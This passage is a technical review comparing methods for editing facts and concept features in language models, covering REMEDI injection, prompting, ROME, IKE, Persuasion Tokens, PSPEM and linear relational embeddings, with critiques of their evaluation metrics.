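Essence measures how similar the model's descriptions of the subject are before and after the edit. It is 40.5 for the prefix and 24.8 for REMEDI. REMEDI also scores lower than the prefix on GPT2-XL (.28 against .39) and Llama-2-13b (.29 against .41). Hernandez and colleagues say REMEDI preserves most of the subject's original features, but ROME and even fine-tuning have higher essence scores. Only replacement, which discards the subject, scores lower.

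A successful edit should cause some of this loss. An opera composer of Euler's time is more likely than a mathematician to come from Venice, and Hernandez and colleagues count the new birthplace as a sensible adjustment. Essence only compares words, so it can't distinguish such an adjustment from damage.

A prompt can also get a high essence score when it fails, because if the sentence about opera has no effect on GPT-J, the model describes Euler just as before. The prefix fails on efficacy in 19.8% of cases. Suppose that an unaffected description scores 60, since random sampling makes even two unedited completions differ. The successful cases would then average $(40.5 - 0.198 \times 60)/0.802 \approx 36$, still well above 24.8. This estimate is rough, because efficacy is a lenient test and a prompt may pass it without affecting the description. Still, some of the gap probably exists because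 injection loses more of the old subject than prompting does.

The failures that Hernandez and colleagues print show how this can go wrong:

- An edit that makes Wiener schnitzel come from Japan turns it into a Japanese anime series.
- An edit that gives London the twin city of Munich makes London a city in Munich, and also the capital of Munich.
- An edit that moves the sitcom *My Name Is Earl* to the network CBS also moves it to 1972 and makes it the first television series in colour.
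- An edit that makes the footballer Viktor Klonaridis a quarterback produces the word "quarterback" over and over.

In the schnitzel case, GPT-J writes something plausible about a Japanese thing, but nothing in the text still indicates a food. Hernandez and colleagues add that GPT-J may already have been wrong about many of these subjects before the edit, so the edit may not have caused every error.

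### A vector longer than the one it edits

The length of the edit direction may explain some of this. On CounterFact, unlike in the occupation experiment, the edit direction is much longer than the subject representation, and the edited representation is sometimes more than twice as long as the original.

Length matters because a long edit direction weakens the original subject representation. Suppose, for illustration, that the edit direction is three times as long as the subject representation and at right angles to it. Their sum is $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.2$ times as long as the original. Each transformer block first rescales its input to a standard size, so the next block receives the original representation at about $1/3.2$, or 32%, of its former strength. The sum still contains the information that schnitzel is a food, but "Japan" is now three times as strong.

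Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the vector may need to be long to attract attention heads in later layers, since training rewards text about the new attribute. They doubt that these lengths are abnormal for the model, because unedited subject representations also vary in length, from an average below 100 on CounterFact to above 1,500 for the first names. But they edited the two datasets at different layers, and hidden states tend to grow as each layer adds to them, so this comparison doesn't show whether the lengths are abnormal. A better check would shrink the vector in steps and measure efficacy and essence at each step. If essence recovered well before efficacy fell, much of the damage would be avoidable.

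### Does injection leave the neighbours alone?

In the table, REMEDI has a perfect neighbourhood score and ROME has 79.1. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that ROME changes facts about related subjects roughly 21% of the time, while REMEDI never does.

REMEDI scores 100 because of how the test is set up. When the question is about another fashion house, such as Armani, the program adds no vector. The unedited GPT-J answers, so the answer can't change, however destructive the vector would have been. The prefix and replacement score 100 for the same reason. But ROME's new weights stay in place for every question, so ROME is tested with its edit active.

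The figure of 21% is also doubtful. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, gave ROME a neighbourhood score of 78.5 on GPT-J, almost the same as the 79.1 here. They used Meng and colleagues' counting method, which gives the unedited model a score of only 83.2. If the 79.1 comes from the same method, most of the missing 21 points are errors that GPT-J makes without any edit, and ROME lowers the score by a net four or five points.

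Zheng and colleagues also placed one sentence stating the new fact before questions about neighbouring subjects, and GPT-J's score fell from 83.2 to 37.9. By this measure, a plain prompt does far more damage than ROME. Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer (2026), in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, found the same problem in newer models. A bare statement of the new fact lowered the score from 89.4 to 49.4 in Llama 3 8B and from 87.8 to 38.6 in Qwen2.5-14B. When the prompt contains "London", the models tend to repeat it for any company.

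A like-for-like test would give every method the same switch. For a weight edit, someone could keep both the original and edited weights and load the edited ones only for questions about Versace. ROME would then also score 100, but it would need extra memory.

The more informative version of the test keeps every edit active. For injection, this requires texts that mention both companies and end with a question about Armani, with the vector added at Versace's name. The final token can attend to the edited hidden state, so London could leak into the answer about Armani, just as it does from a sentence in the prompt. The test should also cover mistakes in applying the vector, such as adding it to the wrong London Bridge or missing a sentence that calls Versace "the company". It should report the unedited model's score, counted the same way.

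Being able to switch an edit off is a practical advantage, but prompts can be switched off too. This ability comes from the program that decides when to apply the edit, not from the vector.

### A better prompt

Other prompts may also work better than the prefix in the main comparison. Zheng and colleagues report 99.7% efficacy for a single sentence on the same model and dataset, where Hernandez and colleagues report 80.2%. Much of the difference comes from wording, because Zheng and colleagues tested the fact in the same words that had just stated it, so GPT-J only had to copy the last word. They report 91.0% on paraphrased questions, which are closer to the REMEDI test, and Youssef and colleagues report 87.9% on paraphrases with GPT-J. The test records differ between the papers, but a plain sentence seems to succeed between 80 and 91% of the time, still less than REMEDI's 98.2%.

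Zheng and colleagues then improved the prompt. Their method, in-context knowledge editing (IKE), puts 32 worked examples before the new fact. Each example contains an invented new fact, a question and the right response to it, and there are three types:

- Copy examples repeat the new fact in the same words.
- Update examples ask about the new fact in different words and give the new answer.
- Retain examples ask about something else and give the old answer. After a new fact that Messi plays tennis, for instance, a question about who founded Google still gets Larry Page.

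A program searches about 20,000 other CounterFact records and picks the examples most similar to the fact in question. For the scores below, the prompt is also included when the model is tested on neighbours.

| Model | Method | Same wording | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| GPT-J | One sentence | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| GPT-J | IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
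| GPT-J | ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 |
| OPT-175B | No edit | 12.6 | 14.3 | 86.9 |
| OPT-175B | One sentence | 99.6 | 94.1 | 32.3 |
| OPT-175B | IKE | 100 | 98.8 | 85.1 |

The retain examples do the most to protect the neighbours. Without them, GPT-J's neighbourhood score drops to 11.5. Removing the update examples lowers its score on paraphrases to 73.8, while removing the copy examples has little effect. Picking examples at random instead of by similarity lowers the neighbourhood score to 45.0. Using a larger model helps only when the prompt includes the examples. OPT-175B, with 175 billion parameters, almost fully protects neighbours with IKE, but it does worse than GPT-J when given one sentence instead of the examples.

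IKE needs long prompts, averaging 959 tokens, and a large stock of similar facts, much as REMEDI needs training records. Persuasion Tokens, the method of Youssef and colleagues, shortens the prompt to 58 tokens. It places up to ten learned vectors on each side of the new fact. Training adjusts these vectors so that the model responds as it would to the full IKE prompt, but answers questions about neighbours as if there were no edit. The vectors contain no particular fact, so the same ones work for both Versace and Euler. On GPT-J the method reaches 98.4% on paraphrases and a neighbourhood score of 81.3. On Llama 3 8B it reaches 99.8% on paraphrases and a neighbourhood score of 88.6, less than a point below the unedited model's.

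The 98.4% is practically equal to REMEDI's efficacy, although the test records differ. This suggests that REMEDI beat a prefix by 18 points mainly because the prefix was untrained. Unlike a text prompt, however, Persuasion Tokens require someone to write vectors into the model's input. Training them for Qwen2.5-7B took over 15 hours, and it takes about 398,000 of the faster runs to save that much time. They also become less effective when the prompt contains many edits. With 100 other edits in between, Llama 3's neighbourhood score fell from 90.2 to 74.8.

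Prompts were less effective in some other tests. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (Nafee, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports 61% success with Llama 3.1 8B for a prefix that begins "Imagine that" and 76% for IKE. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 55.3% and 78.0% with Llama 3.2 3B, and only 36.3% and 58.0% with Mistral 7B. But in tests by Youssef and colleagues, a bare statement scored 100% with Llama 3 8B.

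Differences in scoring may explain some of this variation. Nafee and colleagues describe success as the model outputting the new answer, which is harder than ranking it above the old one. But Wang and colleagues use the usual lenient definition, so differences in the models and the wording of the prompts must matter too. Success rates for prompting methods range from 36 to 100%, so no single figure can represent prompting in a comparison with injection.

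Both papers also show that prompting has its own trade-off between making the edit work and leaving neighbouring facts unchanged. Nafee and colleagues trained a small model to choose which retain examples to keep, and rewarded it only when the edit worked. Success rose from 76 to 89%, but the share of neighbours that kept their old value fell from 76 to 66%. Wang and colleagues found that this kind of reward leads the selection model to discard the examples that protect neighbours. When they added a penalty for changed neighbours, success on Llama 3.2 3B reached 92.0%, and 57.7% of neighbours kept their value, compared with 34.7% under the earlier method.

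### Do larger models cling to what they know?

A prompt usually makes the new answer more likely without removing the old one, and sometimes the increase is too small to change the model's answer. Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) call these failures "stubborn knowledge" in *PromptCD*. In one case, they told Llama-2-7B-chat that the official language of France is English and asked for the official language of a Frenchman's country. The logit (pre-softmax score) of "English" rose from 12.2 to 17.1, while that of "French" fell from 19.3 to 17.6. The remaining gap of 0.516 makes "French" about 1.7 times as probable as "English" ($e^{0.516} \approx 1.7$), so the model still answers "French".

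*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters with false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", each followed by a question about the same fact. Larger models kept the memorised answer more often, as one might expect given that they know more. The rank correlation between model size and the rate of memorised answers was +0.53.

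*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in older models. A false statement in the prompt raised the logit of the false answer by 9.69 in a model with 111 million parameters, but by only 2.30 in one with 13 billion. A rise of 2.30 still multiplies the false answer's odds by about ten relative to a word whose logit doesn't change. The trend also appears in tasks that don't ask for facts. *When Less is More* (2026) trained models of 0.6 to 90 billion parameters to compress texts, and the larger ones more often replaced facts in the text with their own knowledge.

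Even so, the models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested usually followed the prompt, giving the memorised answer in 24% of cases on average. The rate was 58% for official languages and 7% for company headquarters, the type of fact in the Versace example. Some of the smaller models may not have known the headquarters, though. Phrasing mattered more than model size. In Qwen3-14B, changing the question to a sentence that opens with "Of course" shifted the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. A passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on the false claim made the false answer more likely in all 31 models. Further training after the first stage had no consistent effect. It lowered the rate of memorised answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-following version of Ministral 3.

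Fame has a less consistent effect than the Versace example suggests. In 17 of the 31 models, the false statement was less effective for countries with more common names, but Qwen3-32B, the largest model, did not show this pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest this is because a model trained on enough text stores even obscure facts firmly. If so, a subject's fame becomes less useful for predicting when a prompt will fail.

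The strongest models tested so far also mostly follow the prompt. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents arguing for wrong answers to questions the models could answer correctly on their own. On most datasets, the models gave the document's answer more than half the time. They kept their own answers mainly on a dataset of openly absurd claims. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers more often than the other three models.

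About a third of the responses pointed out the conflict, and these were much more likely to keep the true answer. Smaller models rarely object. *Cited but Unused* (2026) looked for answers that give both values and object to the source. It found none in models below 7 billion parameters and one at 7 billion, but Qwen2.5-14B gave such answers in a quarter of the records. Efficacy doesn't capture this behaviour, because it only compares the probabilities of two words.

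The task also matters. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) asked models to turn structured data, some of it false, into prose. A judge model rated the texts from false data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than those from true data, though another judge found an effect three to four times as large. A model has less need to draw on its stored knowledge when it writes up supplied facts than when it answers a question.

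When a prompt fails, more prompting may not help much. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, collected cases in which a model had ignored the text in its prompt. Better prompting recovered 8 to 23% of them, depending on the model and dataset. An earlier method that changes hidden states recovered 49 to 69.5% on one of the two datasets, and their own method recovered more. Both methods act on the last token of the prompt and push the model toward using the text it has been given, so the fact still has to come from the prompt and is not injected into the subject representation.

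## Adding a feature to a common noun

A common noun such as "olive" names a kind of thing, rather than an individual like Versace or Leonhard Euler. People describe a kind mostly by its features. Olives, for example, are green, edible and often found in salads. Hernandez and colleagues also used REMEDI to add features to nouns, such as "is made of metal" to "olive", and then checked how GPT-J's predictions about the noun's other features changed. A metal olive should be hard, probably shiny, and inedible. If an edit shifts GPT-J's predictions in all these ways, it has arguably changed the concept and not just one sentence about it.

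### Which features go together

The nouns and features come from norms that the psychologist Ken McRae and three colleagues published in 2005. The norms cover 541 nouns and 2,526 features, and list how many of 30 people named each feature for each noun. If 24 of the 30 named "is made of metal" for "knife", that feature has a probability of .8 for "knife".

Hernandez and colleagues sorted the features into three groups for each edit:

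- Original features are those that people named for the noun itself, such as "is green" for "olive".
- Correlated features tend to accompany the added feature in other nouns, as "is shiny" accompanies "is made of metal".
- Random features have no particular link to the edit, so they show whether it raises probabilities indiscriminately.

To find the correlated features, they estimated how likely a feature $g$ is, given a feature $f$:

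$$p(g \mid f) = \frac{\sum_{c} p(f \mid c)\, p(g \mid c)}{N_f}$$

The sum runs over all nouns $c$, and $N_f$ is the number of nouns for which at least one person named $f$. The formula treats all nouns as equally common and assumes that, for a given noun, people name the two features independently of each other.

Suppose that people named "is made of metal" for only three nouns. All the numbers here are invented:

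| Noun | "is made of metal" | "is shiny" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | .8 | .5 | .40 |
| Spoon | .5 | .4 | .20 |
| Bell | .5 | .2 | .10 |

The products add up to .70, and dividing by three gives .23. Hernandez and colleagues kept only feature pairs that scored above .1, so this pair would be included.

The result isn't quite a conditional probability. If all nouns are equally common, the divisor should be the sum of the "metal" column, 1.8, which would give .39. Dividing by the number of nouns instead makes every score too low, by a factor that depends on the added feature. The scores still separate related from unrelated features, but they are a rough standard for judging a model.

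### Injection against a prefix prompt

Each record starts from a pair of correlated features and a randomly chosen noun that has neither. One feature is the attribute to add, and the other is used to test the edit. For "olive", REMEDI would be trained to turn "is made of metal" into an edit direction that makes GPT-J more likely to continue "An olive is" with "shiny". For longer features, the target is a word that is hard to guess from the rest of the phrase, such as "eating" in "used for eating" or "grows" in "grows on trees". Hernandez and colleagues used 5,000 records for training and 5,000 for testing. They made the edit at layer 12 and left out the prior loss, the term that lowers the probability of an old answer.

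They compared REMEDI with a prefix prompt, such as "An olive is made of metal". The changes below are in percentage points of probability, with standard deviations in brackets, and $r$ is the correlation between GPT-J's probabilities and the human figures.

| Features | Measure | No edit | Prefix prompt | REMEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Change | – | 0.4 (0.7) | 7.1 (5.2) |
| Correlated | $r$ | .11 | .16 | .29 |
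| Original | Change | – | 0.0 (1.7) | 0.5 (3.6) |
| Original | $r$ | .26 | .25 | .19 |
| Random | Change | – | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.2 (0.9) |

Injection raises the probability of correlated features by 7.1 points, while the prefix raises it by only 0.4. Injection also makes the probabilities correlate better with the human co-occurrence scores, raising $r$ from .11 to .29. The probabilities of random features barely change, so REMEDI doesn't simply make every feature more likely.

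The changes in the original features are harder to interpret. Hernandez and colleagues call them "absolute", but their formula subtracts the old probability from the new one and keeps the sign, so rises and falls cancel in the average. The changes in the table must be signed, because unsigned changes couldn't average 0.0 with a standard deviation of 1.7. An average of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 3.6 means that injection noticeably changed many original features, raising some and lowering others. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the features that fell conflict with the new one, as edible does with metal. They don't report conflicting and compatible features separately, though, so the fall in $r$ from .26 to .19 could reflect sensible adjustments or damage.

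One figure shows the effect of adding "is used for chopping wood" to seven nouns. An arrow for each feature runs from its log-probability before the edit to its log-probability afterwards. The correlated features end up with high probabilities, and the original and random features with lower ones. Because the scale is logarithmic, a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand produces as long an arrow as a rise from 1% to 100%, so the arrows show the direction of a change in probability better than its size.

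People usually chop wood with an axe, so the correlated features in this figure are presumably features of axes. GPT-J might then be representing an olive with an unusual use, or it might be processing the noun as if it were "axe". The second possibility is a real concern because the vectors that REMEDI adds to nouns, like those it adds to famous subjects, are much longer than the representations they edit.

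### A changed concept or readier words?

Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the edits "modify concepts' relations globally rather than simply priming the LM". Priming here means making certain words more likely without changing what the model represents about olives. The experiment gives limited support for their conclusion, mainly because of how they trained the editor.

REMEDI was trained to raise correlated features, and the main test measures how far it raises them. The test pairs differ from the training pairs but draw on the same features. With 5,000 training pairs and at most 2,526 features, each feature appears in about four training pairs on average. The editor could learn from the norms themselves that "metal" goes with "shiny", "hard" and "heavy", and $W$ could store those links without GPT-J contributing any. The prefix prompt had no such training, so the gap between 7.1 and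 0.4 points overstates the advantage of injection itself.

REMEDI also adds nearly the same vector to "olive", "spider" and "airplane" when the attribute is the same, so any difference in the results must come from how the upper layers combine that vector with the noun. A rise in correlated features for all seven nouns in the chopping example is therefore weak evidence about whether the model inferred what each object would be like with its new use.

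The correlation with human judgements is better evidence for a changed concept. Training treated every pair above the .1 threshold alike, so it didn't directly reward GPT-J for giving strongly related features more probability than weakly related ones. Some of the rise in $r$ may therefore come from associations the model already had. But a correlation of .29 accounts for only about 8% of the variance ($.29^2 \approx .08$). A higher correlation may not have been possible, since the threshold removes the weakest pairs and people often leave out features that are too obvious to mention.

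Models learn networks of features that an edit could draw on. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) trained models on text about invented things with made-up names, whose shared properties placed them in a hidden family tree. After a model learned a new property of one thing, it extended that property to the thing's closest relative more readily than to distant ones. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the text, and it was weaker in larger models given the same amount of data. However, the models learned these properties through training, so the experiment doesn't show that adding a vector to one hidden state would spread a property in the same way.

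A test to distinguish a changed concept from a more likely word would use sentences for which the two explanations lead to different predictions. If an edit only makes "shiny" more likely, it should also do so after "An olive is never". If the model represents the olive as metal, it should also predict that a magnet will attract the olive when the text says the metal is iron, even if magnets never appeared in the editor's training data.

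Researchers who edit weights have used a test of this kind. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) treats a concept as a name with a definition, replaces the definition, and examines how this affects the concept's instances. If "publisher" gets a new definition, Victoria University Press may no longer be one. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) applied the weight editor ROME to the same dataset. The definitions changed, but the models still recognised the instances as belonging to the old concept. Concepts also proved harder to edit than facts about individuals. A model can evidently learn to repeat a new definition without applying it. REMEDI's noun experiment has no comparable test.

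### A learned prompt between words and injection

Cai and colleagues repeated all three REMEDI experiments while testing their own method, PSPEM (Prefix Soft-Prompt Editing Method). A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors placed where the first words of a prompt would go. Each vector is the same size as a word's starting vector but doesn't have to match any word's.

PSPEM runs the sentence stating the new fact through the model and takes the hidden state of its last token, at layer 12 in GPT-J. A small trained network, two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, turns this state into three vectors. For GPT-J, the two matrices together have about 67 million entries, four times as many as REMEDI's $W$. The three vectors replace the sentence at the front of the prompt, and the model's own weights stay frozen.

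Like REMEDI, PSPEM uses a target loss and a KL loss, but its KL loss keeps the model close to how it behaves when given the original sentence, rather than to the unedited model. PSPEM therefore learns to imitate a text prompt, except where the prompt might give the wrong answer.

This puts the method between prompting and injection. As with a text prompt, every later token can attend to the three vectors, the subject representation changes only through attention, and there is no need to find the last token of the subject's name. As with injection, the method needs training data and access to the model's internal vectors, and a person can't read the result. The vectors could also affect statements about other subjects, as a text prompt does. Cai and colleagues didn't measure this, because they set the neighbourhood score to 100 for all methods that don't change the weights.

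Their results on the first two tasks were:

| Measure | Model | Prefix prompt | REMEDI | PSPEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, efficacy | GPT2-XL | 83.8 | 97.4 | 99.7 |
| | GPT-J | 80.2 | 100 | 99.9 |
| CounterFact, consistency | GPT2-XL | 38.1 | 27.2 | 38.5 |
| | GPT-J | 40.4 | 24.2 | 35.7 |
| Occupations, accuracy | GPT2-XL | 57.9 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| | GPT-J | 55.5 | 67.1 | 71.6 |
| Occupations, fluency | GPT2-XL | 633.9 | 352.8 | 621.6 |
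| | GPT-J | 626.3 | 622.0 | 627.0 |

The efficacy scores confirm that REMEDI overwrites facts about famous subjects more reliably than a plain sentence prefixed to the prompt does. Two of the CounterFact figures, the prefix's 80.2 in GPT-J and REMEDI's fluency of 597.0 in GPT2-XL, are identical to those of Hernandez and colleagues, so Cai and colleagues may have reused some results instead of rerunning every experiment.

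Results for GPT-J conflict on consistency, the similarity of the generated text to texts about other subjects with the new attribute. Hernandez and colleagues reported a higher score for REMEDI than for the prefix, while Cai and colleagues reported 24.2 for REMEDI and 40.4 for the prefix. Until someone explains the reversal, consistency scores can't show which method produces better text about the new fact.

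For occupations, REMEDI's accuracy in GPT-J is close to the original 66%. In GPT2-XL, its accuracy is far higher than the original 27%, but the text is extremely repetitive. For Daniel, an army photographer, the model with REMEDI kept repeating "photographer license". The fluency score of 352.8 is similar to PSPEM's scores when its KL loss has zero weight, so the KL penalty in this version of REMEDI may have been too weak.

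#### Where the soft prompt's advantage comes from

Cai and colleagues also varied parts of PSPEM in GPT-J, which helps separate the effect of the training from the effect of where the vectors go. Without the target loss, PSPEM learned only to imitate the sentence, and its accuracy on occupations was 53.9%, compared with 55.5% for the sentence itself. PSPEM's gain over the text therefore depends on the labelled answers, and REMEDI's probably does too.

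In another variant, PSPEM took its information from the attribute's tokens, as REMEDI does, rather than the whole sentence. Accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.4%, only slightly above REMEDI's 67.1%. When both methods use the attribute's tokens, placing vectors in front of the prompt is about as accurate as adding one to the name. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since PSPEM also has more trained parameters.

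PSPEM and REMEDI still affect the model differently. Cai and colleagues compared GPT2-XL's predictions in its last five layers under each method with its predictions after a text prompt. On CounterFact, the divergence from the prompted predictions was 0.17 for PSPEM, 1.53 for REMEDI and 1.42 with no prompt. PSPEM is trained directly for this similarity, so its low divergence is unsurprising. REMEDI's high divergence suggests that injection produces the new fact without reproducing the prompt's other effects.

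### Nouns keep their old features

For nouns, Cai and colleagues measured the average probability of a feature's target word and how often the word's probability exceeded 1%. Hernandez and colleagues call the "related" features "correlated". All figures are percentages.

| Features | Method | GPT2-XL: average | GPT2-XL: above 1% | GPT-J: average | GPT-J: above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | No prompt | 0.4 | 9 | 0.4 | 9 |
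| Related | Prefix prompt | 1 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Related | REMEDI | 25 | 56 | 27 | 64 |
| Related | PSPEM | 4 | 41 | 21 | 41 |
| Original | No prompt | 2 | 39 | 3 | 43 |
| Original | Prefix prompt | 2 | 47 | 3 | 54.9 |
| Original | REMEDI | 14 | 41 | 17 | 44 |
| Original | PSPEM | 1 | 26 | 5 | 41 |

REMEDI again raises related features far more than a prefix prompt does. But it also raises the average for original features from 3% to 17% in GPT-J, and from 2% to 14% in GPT2-XL. Cai and colleagues conclude that REMEDI strengthens the original features when it should remove them. In their example, the model should treat a banana with four legs as an animal, and no longer as something that cannot move.

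The share of original features above 1% hardly changes, so the rise must be concentrated in a minority of them. If the features above 1% account for nearly all of the average, their average in GPT-J went from about 7% ($.03/.43$) to nearly 40% ($.17/.44$). The edit apparently made features that already had some probability much more likely. The lack of a prior loss may partly explain this, since nothing in REMEDI's training on nouns rewards lowering an original feature's probability.

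However, a model shouldn't always forget a concept's original features. A metal olive can still be small and green, though it can't be edible. By the standard Cai and colleagues use, a method that erased the olive completely would score best on original features. PSPEM's fall from 39% to 26% in GPT2-XL could include the loss of features that are compatible with the new one. Neither paper separates compatible features from conflicting ones, a comparison that would show whether the concept changed sensibly.

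The two papers also report different effect sizes. Hernandez and colleagues found a rise of 0.5 points for original features in GPT-J, while Cai and colleagues found a rise of 14 points. Differences in training or feature scoring could explain this gap. Cai and colleagues didn't report results for random features either, so their version of REMEDI may have raised the probability of feature words in general. Several entries are identical for both models, which is another reason not to rely on the exact values. The safest conclusion is that injection adds related features without reliably removing the old ones.

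### Redefining words in newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the noun experiment, in which one feature is added by injection, on a newer model. Recent work has mostly used prompts to replace a word's whole meaning. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) includes an early test of this kind, in which the model must give the first digit of π after a prompt redefines π as 462. The smallest models chose the redefined answer more often than chance, but in over half of the model series the largest model scored at or below chance. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) gave physical constants and units of measure new values. They also found that larger models did worse, and that these models were more confident in their wrong answers.

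Ordinary words are easier to redefine, at least temporarily. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, using 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words. For example, if "letter" is redefined as "mouse", the model should complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". Averaged over all pairs, the redefined word rose from 0% to 59%, and the usual word fell from 18% to 2%. This effect is much larger than the prefix's effect on GPT-J, but it comes from an explicit instruction to a model trained to follow instructions.

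One ordinary sentence, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", was enough to undo the new meaning and make the model prefer "mouse" again. Without a redefinition, the same sentence had almost no effect. The instruction also made the redefined words somewhat more likely in sentences where they didn't fit, which Goworek and Dubossarsky attribute to priming. They acknowledge that they can't tell from their results whether the model reinterpreted a word or was only primed, so prompts have the same problem as the olive experiment.

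In the closest recent test of injection, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) replaced one concept with another. They used sentences that imply a concept without naming it. For example, a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light implies a black hole and should end with "event horizon". To get a vector for a concept, they put its name in a short text, followed by an unrelated sentence about Paris. They averaged the hidden states over that sentence and subtracted what those positions normally contain. They then added the new concept's vector to the hidden state, with or without removing the old concept's vector. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each answer was among the model's ten most probable words, for one version of the method.

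| Model | Replace: new answer | Replace: old answer | Add only: new answer | Add only: old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.5 | 17.2 | 39.6 | 38.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.0 | 11.8 | 40.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 48.6 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27.6 | 31.8 | 20.1 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.2 | 3.8 | 58.0 | 8.3 |

Random vectors of the same length brought the new answer into the top ten in less than 5% of trials. This experiment is better evidence of a changed concept than the olive experiment, because the concept vectors came from the concepts' names and were not trained to produce the answers. The model had to get from the new concept to its answer by itself. In many trials the new answer still did not reach the top ten, which is a lenient standard.

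The add-only results fit what Cai and colleagues found for nouns. Adding a vector brings in the new concept nearly as often as replacement does, but it leaves the old answer in the top ten about 1.5 to 2.5 times as often. REMEDI also only adds a vector, so an explicit removal step might help it with conflicting features. But a metal olive is a harder case than a swap. Gong and colleagues could replace one familiar concept with another, while a model has probably never had to represent a metal olive. An editor would also have to remove "edible" without removing "small" and "green".

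## Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

It is easier to test an edit for side effects when the subject is a city than when it is an olive, because a city's country, language and continent are separate facts with short answers. To make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan but still give French as its language, an edit has to change whatever in the subject representation leads to "France" without changing whatever leads to "French".

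One approach is to work out how the model gets from the subject representation to its answer, then run that calculation backwards. Hernandez and colleagues did this in their paper on relations, which is separate from the REMEDI paper and is where the Miles Davis example comes from.

### A linear map from subject to answer

They treat everything above a chosen layer as a single function, $F$. Its input is $s$, the subject representation at "Davis". Its output is $o$, the last token's hidden state at the last layer, from which the model computes "trumpet". $F$ isn't linear, but near any one subject $s_0$ a linear function approximates it:

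$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + W(s - s_0) = Ws + b, \qquad b = F(s_0) - W s_0$$

The matrix $W$ is the Jacobian of $F$. Each entry gives the rate at which one entry of $o$ changes with one entry of $s$. Standard software can calculate these rates from the model itself, so there is no editor to train. Hernandez and colleagues compute $W$ and $b$ for eight examples of a relation, such as eight musicians and their instruments, and average the results. They call the averaged map a linear relational embedding (LRE):

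$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

The number $\beta$ is needed because the slopes in $W$ are too shallow. In the four relations checked, $F$ changed 2.5 to 4.3 times as much between two real subjects as $W$ predicted. The value of $\beta$ chosen for GPT-J was 2.25. Faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the map and the model give the same top word, averaged 59% with that value and 43% with $\beta = 1$.

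Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, including facts about people and places, common-sense facts, word forms and social stereotypes, and counted only facts that the model already got right. In 48% of the relations, the linear map reproduced the model's answer for most subjects. GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The relations with the worst results mostly have people or companies as answers, and the researchers suggest that there are too many possible names for one layer to encode linearly.

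Eight examples may also be too few. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used more data per relation and a different training objective, and found linear encoding where the earlier paper had reported none. But it trained its maps to predict the answers, so the maps, like probes, could rely on information the model doesn't use.

### Running the map backwards

To make Davis a guitarist, Hernandez and colleagues first run the model on an actual guitarist, Cat Stevens, whose subject representation is $s'$ and whose output is $o'$. If the map is accurate, then $o = \beta W s + b$ and $o' = \beta W s' + b$. Subtracting one from the other removes $b$:

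$$o' - o = \beta W (s' - s)$$

Solving for the difference between the two subjects gives the edit direction:

$$\Delta s = s' - s = \tfrac{1}{\beta} W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

They drop the factor $1/\beta$ from this formula because longer vectors work better. They replace the inverse with a low-rank pseudoinverse, $W^\dagger$, which keeps only the directions in $s$ that strongly affect $o$. An exact inverse divides by the size of each effect, so directions with almost no effect would add a lot of noise to the edit.

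An edit passes Hernandez and colleagues' causality test if the first token of the new answer becomes the model's top prediction. This test is stricter than efficacy, which only requires the new answer to become more probable than the old one. On average, 81% of edits passed in GPT-J, with rates above 90% for capital cities but under 60% for people's occupations. For almost every relation, the edit worked more often than the map matched the model, so a rough map can be good enough for editing. These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the layer and the rank of the pseudoinverse separately for each relation to get the best result. Edits at later layers also worked less well, and the researchers suspect that information about the old subject leaks through from the unedited layers below.

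The LRE edit needs far less data than REMEDI, which trains on thousands of records. But REMEDI's editor works for every relation in its training data and can take the new attribute from a sentence. The LRE method needs a new map for each relation, and the relation has to be roughly linear. It also needs a donor, another subject for which the model already gives the desired answer. One advantage of the LRE formula is that it subtracts the old answer, $o$, so a trumpeter and a pianist get different vectors, whereas REMEDI gives both the same one. Neither paper compares the two methods on the same facts.

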